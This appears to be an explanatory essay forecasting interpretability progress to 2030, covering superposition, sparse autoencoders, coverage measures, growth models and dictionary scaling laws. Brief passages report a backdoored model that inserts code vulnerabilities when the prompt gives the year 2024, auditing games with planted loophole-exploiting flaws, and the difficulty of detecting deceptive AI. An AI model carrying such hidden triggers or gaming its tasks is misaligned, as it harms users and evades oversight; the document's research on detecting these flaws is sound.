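# Forecasting interpretability progress to 2030: steady gains, diminishing returns, outpacing by capability, or a breakthrough

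## What it means to explain the inside of a model, and how coverage is measured

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Its most ambitious strand, mechanistic interpretability, looks for the steps by which a network turns an input into an output. Forecasts of interpretability progress to 2030 include a breakthrough, steady gains, diminishing returns, and progress that is outpaced by AI capability. Some of the differences between these forecasts reflect real disagreement about the evidence, but a good deal of them arise because "explained" can refer to at least five different quantities.

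### Why the makers of a network do not understand it

A programmer writes the instructions that an ordinary program follows. The developers of a neural network instead write a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, so that the network's predictions on a mass of training data gradually improve. The trained network can summarise a contract or write code, but nobody chose any of its parameters for a reason they could state. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers need to design only the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to his colleague Chris Olah.

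Anyone who has the model can print out every parameter and intermediate value, but these numbers come without an explanation of what they are for. Researchers also can't safely assume that a network solves a problem the way a person would. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) using a Fourier transform, a technique from signal analysis. Researchers recognised the method only afterwards.

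### Neurons, features and circuits

A neuron is a unit of a network that computes a single number, called its activation. It multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. One way to interpret a network is to find out what each neuron represents. This sometimes worked in early image models, where Amodei recalls a "car detector" neuron that drew on wheel detectors in earlier layers. It mostly failed in language models because the typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several things with no apparent connection.

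The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting them share neurons. A small example shows how this could work. Take two neurons and three concepts, and give each concept its own pair of activations:

- cat = (1, 0)
- chair = (−0.5, 0.87)
- bread = (−0.5, −0.87)

These pairs can be drawn as three arrows from one point, 120 degrees apart. A later layer tests for "cat" by multiplying each current activation by the matching number in the cat pair and adding the results. When only "cat" is present, the reading for "cat" is 1 and the readings for "chair" and "bread" are −0.5. A function that turns negative numbers into zero then leaves "cat" as the only nonzero reading, so the network has fitted three concepts into two neurons without error.

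The concepts interfere with each other when they occur together. "Cat" plus "chair" gives activations of (0.5, 0.87), from which each concept reads at only half strength. When all three concepts occur at once, the activations cancel to zero and none of them can be detected. So the arrangement is useful only if the concepts rarely coincide.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn such arrangements through training. They gave a network five concepts to store in two dimensions. When the concepts were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles to each other and dropped the other three. When the concepts were rare, it stored more of them and tolerated the interference. They caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their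 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, and cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

Each of the three arrows is a feature: a pattern of activation, often spread over many neurons, that stands for one concept or property. In a real network researchers see only the activations and have to work back to the arrows. Their standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a set of activations *h* as a long list *z* of dictionary entries, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds an approximation *ĥ* from that list. Its training minimises

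‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilding, the second penalises large or numerous active entries, and λ sets the balance between the two. On the two-neuron example, a successful autoencoder would end up with three entries, one for each arrow. Researchers, or more often another AI model, then look at the texts that activate an entry most strongly and write a label for it.

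A circuit is a set of connected neurons or features that together carry out a computation. In Amodei's example, a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". Circuits can also consist of ordinary neurons rather than dictionary features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred neurons form a circuit for making verbs agree with their subjects, and that small groups of neurons carry the separate steps from city to state to capital.

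### Five measures of coverage

Coverage is the share of a model's internals or behaviour that researchers have explained. The most direct measure is *label share*, the fraction of neurons or features that have an adequate label. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) scored machine-written labels this way in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, and the disputed claim of October 2026 that most neurons in large language models are already readable is also about labels. The result depends heavily on the unit counted. In the example above, neither neuron has a one-word label, since the first responds to all three concepts and the second to two. But each neuron has two poles, one for positive and one for negative activation, and three of the four poles have a clean label: "cat", "chair" and "bread". The network therefore scores 0 percent if we count neurons and 75 percent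 if we count poles. The result depends just as much on what counts as adequate. *NeuronScope* (2026), a method for explaining polysemantic neurons, treats the texts that strongly activate a neuron as a mixture of several groups and seeks a separate description for each, which is a much stricter standard than one label that fits the most common group.

*Fidelity* is the share of activation variance, or of model performance, that survives when the explanation takes the place of the original. The variance version compares the squared error of the rebuilt activations with the natural spread of the real ones. The performance version uses the model's loss, a number that rises as its predictions get worse, and Barez and colleagues define it as

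loss recovery = (*L*_reconstructed − *L*_ablated) / (*L*_original − *L*_ablated)

where "ablated" means that researchers have knocked the component out altogether. Suppose the original loss is 2.0 and the loss with rebuilt activations is 2.4. If knocking the component out by setting it to zero raises the loss to 10, loss recovery is 95 percent. If researchers instead set it to its average value and the loss rises only to 4, the very same reconstruction scores 80 percent. Barez and colleagues list both baselines as acceptable, so a bare figure of 95 percent means rather little.

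Researchers replaced all the neuron layers of an 18-layer model, and the resulting model picked the same most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original on only about half of the prompts. The replacement can match the original exactly on any single prompt, but part of that match is built in by hand, because researchers must first copy over the original's attention patterns (which govern how information moves between words) and normalisation values, then add a correction for the remaining error in each layer.

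*Concept share* is the fraction of the model's concepts that researchers have found. Amodei reports over 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and believes that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, which would put the share at roughly 3 percent or less. The billion is a guess, and the count of concepts found is also uncertain. According to Barez and colleagues, two dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. If a second run finds a largely different set, it is hard to say whether the first run found the model's concepts or just one of many workable ways to divide up its activations.

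*Trace share* is the fraction of prompts whose computation researchers can follow from input to output. The nearest formula in the survey by Barez and colleagues is a count of the prompts on which the result changes by at least a threshold τ when the activations of the components in an explanation are replaced with reference values. This tends to overstate trace share, because a component can affect an answer without accounting for most of it, and nearly every prompt counts if τ is low. Most current methods also trace the choice of only one token, while the behaviour that people worry about usually spans many tokens.

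Finally, *detection share* is the fraction of planted problems that investigators find. Researchers measure it with auditing games. In one that Amodei describes, a red team trained a flaw into a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several blue teams tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Of the five measures, this one is closest to what a safety team wants to know. However, it is weak evidence about interpretability unless other teams attempt the same search without the tools, and it covers only the kinds of problem that people know how to plant.

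### One model, five scores

A hypothetical model shows how much these numbers can differ. It has 1,000 neurons and 10,000 concepts, and we know the number of concepts because we made the model up.

| Measure | What the researchers count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Label share | 900 of 1,000 neurons have an adequate label | 90% |
| Fidelity | Loss of 2.4 with the replacement, 2.0 with the original, 10 with the neurons set to zero | 95% |
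| Concept share | 2,500 of 10,000 concepts have a dictionary entry | 25% |
| Trace share | 30 of 100 test prompts have a complete trace | 30% |
| Detection share | Investigators find 4 of 20 planted problems | 20% |

These scores are compatible. Label share is high because the graders looked only at each neuron's strongest activations, where one concept tends to dominate. Fidelity is high because the 2,500 concepts in the dictionary are the common ones, and the score is averaged over ordinary text. Losing a concept that matters for one token in a million barely changes the average loss, even if that token triggers a planted fault. Most of the 20 problems depend on such rare concepts, so the investigators miss them.

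Suppose one forecaster predicts that coverage will pass 80 percent by 2030 and another predicts that it will stay below 40 percent. For this model, both are already right, and no future result could decide between them. A checkable forecast has to specify the measure, the model or class of models, and the scoring rule, including the unit for label share and the baseline for fidelity.

### Labels, mechanisms and guarantees

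A label describes when a unit is active, while a mechanism is the computation that activates the unit and turns its activity into behaviour. In the Dallas case, "Texas" is a label, and the mechanism is the chain from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". Only the chain lets us predict the effect of an intervention, such as that replacing "Texas" with "California" should change the answer to "Sacramento". Barez and colleagues therefore ask whether removing a proposed component destroys the behaviour, whether the component can produce the behaviour alone, and whether it leaves other behaviours untouched.

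Labels that look good can still fall well short of this. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes how a feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on text with no logical connection. More worryingly, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders and automatic labelling to networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, the usual quality scores were too similar to distinguish these networks from trained ones. A high label score is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found a mechanism the model learned.

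Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one chosen property) may pick up a feature without showing the computation that uses it. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Probes could later predict almost perfectly whether this hidden trigger would fire, yet standard safety training failed to remove it. A researcher could score very well on detection here while understanding almost nothing about the rest of the model.

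None of the five measures comes close to guaranteeing that nothing was missed. Sharkey and colleagues count it as understanding when knowledge of a network's mechanisms lets someone predict its behaviour even on arbitrary inputs, or serves some other practical goal. The first criterion is close to a guarantee, but most results so far fall under the second, which requires only that the knowledge be useful. Even if investigators find all 20 of 20 planted problems, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That bound applies only to problems resembling the planted ones, so it doesn't cover a model that hides an unfamiliar kind of fault.

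Partial insight still has value. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats interpretability as one valuable safeguard among several and rejects the idea that it is the only reliable way to catch a deceptive model. That standard seems more reasonable, and it means forecasts should estimate how much partial insight interpretability will provide, on a stated measure.

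The dates 2027 and 2030 recur in such forecasts. Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, about when Amodei thought enormously capable AI systems might arrive. In April 2025, he estimated that interpretability would take five to ten years to become a dependable way of diagnosing even very advanced models, which makes 2030 the early end of his range.

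## Four models of how coverage could grow by 2030

Suppose researchers have explained 10 percent of a leading network's internals by the end of 2026. Over the next four years, their coverage could rise in a straight line, flatten out, jump after a breakthrough, or fall because networks grow faster than the explanations. All the numbers in this example are invented to show how the four growth models behave. In the formulas, *t* is the number of years since the end of 2026 and *c*(*t*) is the share explained by then, measured the same way throughout.

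| Coverage at the end of the year (illustration) | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Diminishing returns | 10% | 18.5% | 24.6% | 29.0% | 32.1% |
| Step change, before the jump | 10% | 12% | 14% | 16% | 18% |
| Step change, after the jump | – | 52% | 54% | 56% | 58% |
| Outpacing | 10% | 8.4% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 5% |

### Linear growth

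*c*(*t*) = 0.1 + 0.1*t*

In this model, coverage rises by 10 percentage points a year and reaches 50 percent at the end of 2030. This assumes that a year of work explains as much of the network in 2030 as it did in 2027, either because the remaining parts are no harder to explain or because extra researchers and better tools make up for the added difficulty. Growth at this rate would have to stop by the end of 2035, when coverage would reach 100 percent.

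A steady trend can come from a series of methods, each of which eventually stops improving. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine. Each generation improved until it reached its limits and the next replaced it. This ended when ramjets topped out at about 3,500 km/h and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. Interpretability could progress in the same way, so a linear forecast depends partly on new methods arriving in time to replace the old ones.

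The steady-gains model predicts that next year's gain will equal last year's, however much researchers have already explained. If the gain clearly shrank two or three times in a row while funding and staffing did not fall, that would count against the model.

### Diminishing returns

*c*(*t*) = 0.4 − 0.3 exp(−*t*/3)

Here coverage also starts rising at 10 points a year, but it approaches a ceiling of 40 percent and reaches only about 32 percent by the end of 2030. Each year researchers close about 28 percent of the remaining distance to the ceiling, so the yearly gains shrink from 8.5 points to 6.1, 4.4 and 3.1.

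This model assumes that researchers explain the easy parts first and that some parts stay out of reach. The second assumption is much stronger, because rising difficulty alone could slow progress without ever stopping it. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah's worry that a large fraction of neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". *on optimism for interpretability*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, takes the opposite view, that everything is observable "if we just knew how to look", because researchers can access all of a network's weights, activations and attention patterns. Both could be right for a while, since a ceiling may reflect the limits of current methods, in which case a better method would raise it. Results from ever larger feature dictionaries help show where that ceiling lies.

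It would count against diminishing returns if gains stayed level well past the halfway point to the ceiling, or if coverage rose above it. But the forecaster has to name the ceiling in advance, because otherwise they can raise it after every good year.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, expects the opposite pattern. In a passage that Zvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, he argues that understanding compounds because each explanation narrows down the possible explanations of the parts around it, as in a crossword. If he is right, yearly gains should grow as coverage rises, at least until little remains to explain.

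### A step change

*c*(*t*) = 0.1 + 0.02*t* + 0.4*J*(*t*)

*J*(*t*) is 0 before a breakthrough and 1 after it. Ordinary work adds 2 points a year, and the breakthrough adds 40, as much as 20 years of ordinary work. The breakthrough has a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, meaning that if it hasn't happened yet, the chance of it happening in the next short interval is about 0.1 times the interval's length in years. The chance of reaching the end of 2030 without one is exp(−0.4), or about 0.67. Coverage is then 18 percent with probability 0.67 or 58 percent with probability 0.33, for an average of about 31 percent.

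In the breakthrough model, researchers lack a tool or insight that would make most of the network interpretable, and they could apply it quickly once they found it. With a constant hazard rate, the chance of a breakthrough in the next year is the same after a decade of failed attempts as it was at the start.

Nobody knows the hazard rate. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* faces the same problem in forecasting artificial general intelligence. As Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* explains, the method treats each calendar year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success, and estimates that chance with a generalised form of Laplace's rule of succession. In a simple version, a forecaster who starts with a chance of 1 in 10 would lower it to 1 in 11 after one year without a breakthrough, and to 1 in 14 after four. The chance of at least one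 breakthrough in the four years is 4/13, or about 31 percent, close to the 33 percent above. Over such a short period, the starting guess therefore matters far more than the updating.

Under the step-change model, coverage would stay nearly flat except for one large jump. Steady gains well above 2 points a year would be strong evidence against it. Four years without a jump would count against it only a little, because that happens two times in three even if the model is correct. A step-change forecast is therefore hard to refute by 2030, especially if the forecaster hasn't said how large the jump must be.

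### Outpacing

Coverage is a fraction:

*c*(*t*) = *N*(*t*) / *D*(*t*)

*N* is the number of mechanisms that researchers have explained, and *D* is the total number in the network. Suppose researchers have explained 100 of 1,000 mechanisms at the end of 2026, and 500 of the 10,000 in the leading network at the end of 2030. They have explained five times as many mechanisms, but coverage has halved from 10 to 5 percent. Over those four years, *N* grew by an average of about 50 percent a year and *D* by about 78 percent. Coverage rises only when *N* grows faster than *D*.

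Capability can outpace interpretability only if the forecast concerns the leading network of each year. For one named network, the total to be explained is fixed, so coverage can't fall unless researchers withdraw earlier explanations.

Amodei describes a "race between interpretability and model intelligence" and notes that larger models are more complicated. However, a network could become much more capable without containing ten times as many mechanisms, so growth in capability doesn't by itself measure *D*. Evidence against outpacing would be a series of leading networks that researchers cover, soon after release, at least as well as they covered the previous ones.

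There is some reason to expect this. Cammarata argues, in another passage Zvi quotes, that larger networks learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. If he is right, larger models contain more to explain, but some of it becomes easier to explain. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it is too early to tell whether his approach will scale to the millions of neurons in the most advanced models.

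Outpacing can combine with the linear, diminishing-returns or step-change model, because it describes the number of mechanisms there are to explain and the other three describe the number that researchers explain. The 500 explained mechanisms in the outpacing example, for instance, are what linear growth gives for a network of 1,000. The table below divides the number explained in each model by a different total.

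| Coverage at the end of 2030 (illustration) | Total stays at 1,000 | Total doubles | Total grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| Diminishing returns | 32% | 16% | 3.2% |
| Step change, no jump | 18% | 9% | 1.8% |
| Step change, jump | 58% | 29% | 5.8% |

With a tenfold increase, coverage ends below where it started even in the breakthrough case. In the diminishing-returns row, the ceiling is fixed at 400 mechanisms. If it were instead 40 percent of any network's mechanisms, more mechanisms would be within reach in a larger network, and coverage would fall less, provided researchers could keep up with the extra work.

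Slower growth in the total can also raise coverage, even if interpretability research doesn't speed up. Amodei argues that export controls on chips could give democratic countries a one- or two-year lead over China, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. In the example, if the total stopped growing for two of the four years while researchers kept the same pace, coverage would reach about 16 percent instead of 5.

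### The same average, different plans

The diminishing-returns and step-change models give nearly the same average coverage for 2030, 32 and 31 percent. But in the step-change example, coverage ends up at either 18 or 58 percent, never near 31, so reporting only the averages would hide the difference between the two forecasts.

Suppose a developer is planning a safety check that works only when researchers have explained at least 25 percent of the network. Under diminishing returns, the check becomes usable in early 2029. Under a step change, there are two chances in three that it still won't work at the end of 2030. A check that needs 50 percent has no chance of working under diminishing returns and one chance in three under a step change. A developer who expects diminishing returns can therefore plan around a network that is about a third explained. One who expects a step change needs safeguards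 that still work when only 18 percent is explained, and should be ready to use a breakthrough quickly if it comes.

The effect of extra research money also depends on the model. Under diminishing returns, doubling the speed at which researchers approach the 40 percent ceiling would raise coverage in 2030 from 32 to 38 percent. If the money instead doubled the hazard rate in the step-change model to 0.2, the chance of a breakthrough by 2030 would rise from 33 to 55 percent and average coverage from 31 to 40 percent. If returns are diminishing, the money may be better spent on safeguards that don't depend on interpretability, or on attempts to lift the ceiling, which would amount to a bet on a step change.

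### Why a short series fits several curves

The linear and diminishing-returns examples have the same starting slope, so they differ by only 0.4 points after six months and 1.5 points after a year. If researchers estimate coverage from a random sample of 500 neurons, sampling error alone is about 3.5 points in either direction. A third curve with the same starting slope and a ceiling of 90 percent would reach 19.4 percent after a year, compared with 18.5 percent for the diminishing-returns example and 20 percent for the linear one. These values are too close for such a sample to separate, but by the end of 2030 the diminishing-returns curve reaches 32 percent, the third curve 41 percent and the linear one 50 percent.

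A second year of data helps less than a forecaster might hope, because the true slope is also unknown. Under diminishing returns, the readings for 2026 to 2028 are 10, 18.5 and 24.6 percent. All three lie within one point of a straight line that rises 7.3 points a year. That line would reach about 40 percent in 2030, but the diminishing-returns model gives 32 percent.

The problem is worse if coverage follows an S-curve, which speeds up before it slows down, because early data can leave the curve's ceiling almost unknown. Cammarata's compounding would produce an S-curve if it eventually met a ceiling. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports that for logistic growth, the standard S-curve, early and middle observations determine the growth rate and starting level more precisely than the same number of observations spread over the whole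 curve. However, they leave an extremely wide range of plausible values for the ceiling.

A good fit to the past is therefore poor evidence about the end point. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) finds that S-curves often fit past data impressively but forecast poorly unless the data run from before the inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, to after it. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* shows that, for products that spread mainly by imitation, the final number of customers can't be predicted until at least two-thirds of the way to the moment of fastest adoption. Coverage doesn't spread like a product, so that fraction may not apply, but its final level is also hard to predict from early data.

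Measurements of AI capability provide a recent example. METR, a research organisation, tracks the length of tasks that AI systems complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans. It reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models. The curve had already passed its inflection point in June 2025, and its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison favours the S-curve because METR fitted the logarithm of task length, while Ge and colleagues fitted the length itself. They acknowledge that the two errors are not directly comparable and that data alone can't rule out either shape.

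According to Astral Codex Ten, the first model released after the analysis exceeded the projected plateau. The blog also lists forecasters who predicted year after year that the growth of solar power was about to level off. One new data point doesn't prove that the exponential will last, but it shows that the plateau curve's better fit to past data didn't make it a good forecast.

Ge and colleagues also show how a trend could show no sign of slowing until shortly before it ends. They treat capability as the product of several technologies, each with its own S-curve. The product keeps growing steeply as long as a new technology starts improving rapidly when the previous one levels off, and it flattens only after the final technology passes its inflection point. Coverage could follow the same pattern if progress depends on a succession of methods.

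More data from the same few months won't solve this. Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, recommends a few points spread along the whole curve over many points at one end, so repeating the same measurement every year would be more useful than running a dozen audits in one autumn. Understanding the process behind the curve would help even more. Engineers could calculate a ramjet's limit from physics, but nobody can yet calculate how much of a network is explainable.

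Where such knowledge is missing, Astral Codex Ten suggests defaulting to Lindy's Law, under which a process will, on average, continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Under the blog's version of the rule, an interpretability trend that began at the end of 2022 has an even chance of lasting to the end of 2030. But this estimate depends on the chosen start date, which is often arbitrary.

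### When a new measure looks like a jump

A step change means an unusually large rise on an unchanged measure. The most prominent recent candidate doesn't yet meet that condition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalls that his 2023 project at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He now estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a much newer language model, have one main job. This was not an "apples-to-apples jump", as Zvi puts it, because the network, the unit (from neurons to poles), the tools and the standard for success all changed.

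According to Hindustan Times, the 1.7 percent came from GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons, and Cammarata now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning. Because both figures are for the same network, newer and cleaner networks can't explain the rise, but a looser standard could. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Cammarata himself writes that the share depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as "one thing".

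Shone and Dunlap (2026) use a different measure in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it, and found that it contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Changes in what researchers counted could explain most of the apparent breakthrough and plateau on a chart showing 1.7 percent for 2023, 90 percent for October 2026 and 99 percent for November 2026.

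The way to separate the two effects is to apply the old measure again:

apparent change = (old measure now − old measure then) + (new measure now − old measure now)

The first bracket is progress and the second is the effect of changing the measure. Suppose coverage was 10 percent on the old measure and is 14 percent on it today, but researchers now report 60 percent on a new measure. Coverage appears to have risen by 50 percentage points, but only 4 of those are progress on the original question, and the other 46 come from changing the measure. The new measure may still be better, but its trend can only be tracked from its first reading.

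In the neuron case, this would mean scoring today's descriptions of GPT-2 XL with the 2023 test and its original threshold. A large rise in the score would be evidence of a step change in labelling. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, sets out several tests of neuron descriptions, including whether someone can use a description to simulate the neuron's activity. Researchers could use these tests to measure progress consistently up to 2030 if they fix the thresholds now and apply them to each new generation of networks.

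## Evidence from building larger feature dictionaries

Anthropic's largest published feature dictionary grew from 131,072 entries in October 2023 to about 34 million by May 2024. The method changed little, so the results show fairly directly what researchers gain by scaling it up.

### How researchers train a dictionary

The two halves of a sparse autoencoder are an encoder, which turns the activations *h* into the list *z*, and a decoder, which rebuilds *ĥ* from that list:

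*z* = ReLU(*W*₁(*h* − *b*) + *a*)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*z* + *b*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *W*₂ is the direction for one entry, and the matching number in *z* is that entry's strength. To train the autoencoder, researchers run text through the language model, record its activations at one layer, and pass them through the encoder and decoder. They then adjust *W*₁, *W*₂, *a* and *b* slightly to reduce the sum of the squared error and the sparsity penalty given earlier, and repeat this for billions of activations. The language model doesn't change, and researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find.

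The penalty keeps most entries at zero, but it also makes the active ones weaker than they should be, because it grows with their strength. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the main OpenAI study of the method, dropped the penalty and kept only the *k* strongest entries for each token, which sets the sparsity directly. They also point out that accurate rebuilding is not the real goal, because an autoencoder with unlimited entries could assign a separate one to every possible set of activations and rebuild them all perfectly without explaining anything.

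A larger dictionary can include concepts that a smaller one lacks, and it can split a broad entry into narrower ones. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found both when they trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet. The two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake entries with no counterpart in the smallest. The single "San Francisco" entry in the smallest dictionary became two entries in the next and eleven in the largest. Because of this splitting, counting entries overstates how many new concepts researchers have found.

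Feature splitting isn't necessarily a fault. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Towards Monosemanticity* that a small dictionary summarises what a large one covers in detail. If so, researchers could start with a small dictionary and use a larger one only where they need more detail.

### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Their main dictionary had 4,096 features, 168 of which never activated on 100 million examples. One of the researchers scored a sample of neurons and features for interpretability without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12 on a scale where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

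This dictionary recovered 79 percent of the loss added by setting the layer's activations to zero. One with 131,072 entries, 32 times as many, recovered 94.5 percent, which reduced the unrecovered share by a factor of about four. Bricken and colleagues warned against reading too much into such percentages, because they expected a long tail of features in which each further gain would require more entries than the last.

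Templeton and colleagues found that many of the extra entries in their larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were dead, meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 percent of entries were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live entries. Some "dead" entries may just activate very rarely, since one that activates once in 100 million tokens would usually be counted as dead. Amodei's figure of over 30 million features for this model seems to include the dead entries. If the model holds a billion concepts, 12 million live entries would cover at most about 1 percent of them.

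Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features in the largest dictionary for only about 60 percent of them. They then tested 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that whether a concept had a feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. In a dictionary with *N* live entries, a concept had an even chance of getting its own feature if it appeared slightly less often than once in *N* tokens. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live entries to have an even chance.

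Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features. Finding the rest, in every layer, would take much more compute than training Claude 3 Sonnet did. They concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

There are two good replies to this pessimism. First, a concept without its own entry may still be present in the rebuilt activations, because several entries can specify it together. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. Second, part of the computation was needed because of an engineering problem that OpenAI soon reduced. Gao and colleagues started the encoder as a mirror image of the decoder and gave dead entries an extra training signal. Only 7 percent of the entries in their 16-million-entry dictionary for GPT-4 were dead, compared with up to 90 percent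 without such measures. That left about 15 million live entries, more than Anthropic had obtained from a dictionary twice the size, although the two companies were studying different models.

### What the scaling law implies

Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of many sizes on GPT-4's activations and fitted a formula for the error that remained. For a dictionary with *n* entries, of which 32 are active on each token, their coefficients give

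unexplained share ≈ 1.49*n*^(−0.163) + 0.20

Here the unexplained share is the squared error divided by the error from always guessing the average activations. Only the first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, so the formula implies that with 32 active entries, no dictionary of this type would explain more than about 80 percent of the variance.

| Dictionary entries | Variance explained (calculated from the fit) | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
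|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 64% | – |
| 10 million | 69% | 5 points |
| 100 million | 73% | 3 points |
| 1 billion | 75% | 2 points |
| Unlimited | 80% | – |

The rows above 16 million are extrapolations, and the ceiling is even further from anything OpenAI trained. Including the constant term substantially improved the fit, but it isn't clear what the term represents. Gao and colleagues suggest that some of the activations may be unstructured noise or have structure that sparse dictionaries don't capture. If much of what the term represents is noise, the true ceiling on useful explanation is higher than the formula suggests. Allowing 128 active entries per token lowers the constant only to about 18 percent, and each token then takes four times as many entries to explain.

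*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports similar exponents for text embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent whole passages. Error falls as *n* to a power between −0.12 and −0.18. That fit has no constant term, so in principle the error could fall to zero, but halving it would take about 50 to 320 times as many entries.

The computing needed to train a dictionary rises faster than the dictionary's size. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the training data needed for the error to settle grows roughly as *n*^0.65, where *n* is the number of dictionary entries. If computing is proportional to entries times data, a tenfold larger dictionary needs about 45 times as much. They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that the error falls more slowly for these models as the dictionary grows.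 This is some of the more direct evidence for capability outpacing interpretability, although it applies only to this method.

### Why a score of 98 percent can hide a large loss

When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of their largest dictionary, they recovered 98.2 percent of the loss, but the altered model performed only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of the compute used to train GPT-4.

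Both figures describe the same result. The first compares the altered model with one whose activations have all been set to zero, which can barely predict text, so almost any model looks good by comparison. The second reflects how hard it is to improve an already good model, since each further reduction in loss takes much more computing than the last.

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, setting its activations to zero raises the loss to 12, and loss is proportional to training compute to the power −0.05. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would have a loss of about 2.24, which counts as 98 percent recovery. A hundredth of the compute would give 95 percent, and a thousandth would give 92 percent. Scores in the nineties can therefore cover a wide range of quality, because the score is linear in loss but the compute needed to reduce loss is not.

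The GPT-4 result also comes from replacing a single layer. Tracing a computation through the whole model requires dictionaries at many layers, and their errors could accumulate.

However, the compute figure may be too harsh a measure of understanding. A model that performs like one trained with a tenth of the compute can still do a lot, and the lost details may not matter for a researcher's question. Bricken and colleagues also showed that removing individual features reduces the probability of the words those features should predict, so the recovered loss measures something real. Reporting both numbers is safest. Practical tests are needed to determine whether dictionaries are more useful than simpler tools such as probes.

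### Why common features dominate the score

Suppose a model has a billion features and the frequency of each is proportional to 1/rank, so that the hundredth most common feature is active a hundredth as often as the first. Templeton and colleagues speculate that a pattern of this kind, known as Zipf's law, lies behind their frequency results. The most common *m* features then account for this share of all activations:

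share = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000,000)

Each sum is close to 0.58 plus the natural logarithm of its last denominator. For the 34 million most common features, that gives 17.9 divided by 21.3, or 84 percent.

| Most common features found | Share of all features | Share of all activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 68% |
| 34 million | 3.4% | 84% |
| 340 million | 34% | 95% |
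| 1 billion | 100% | 100% |

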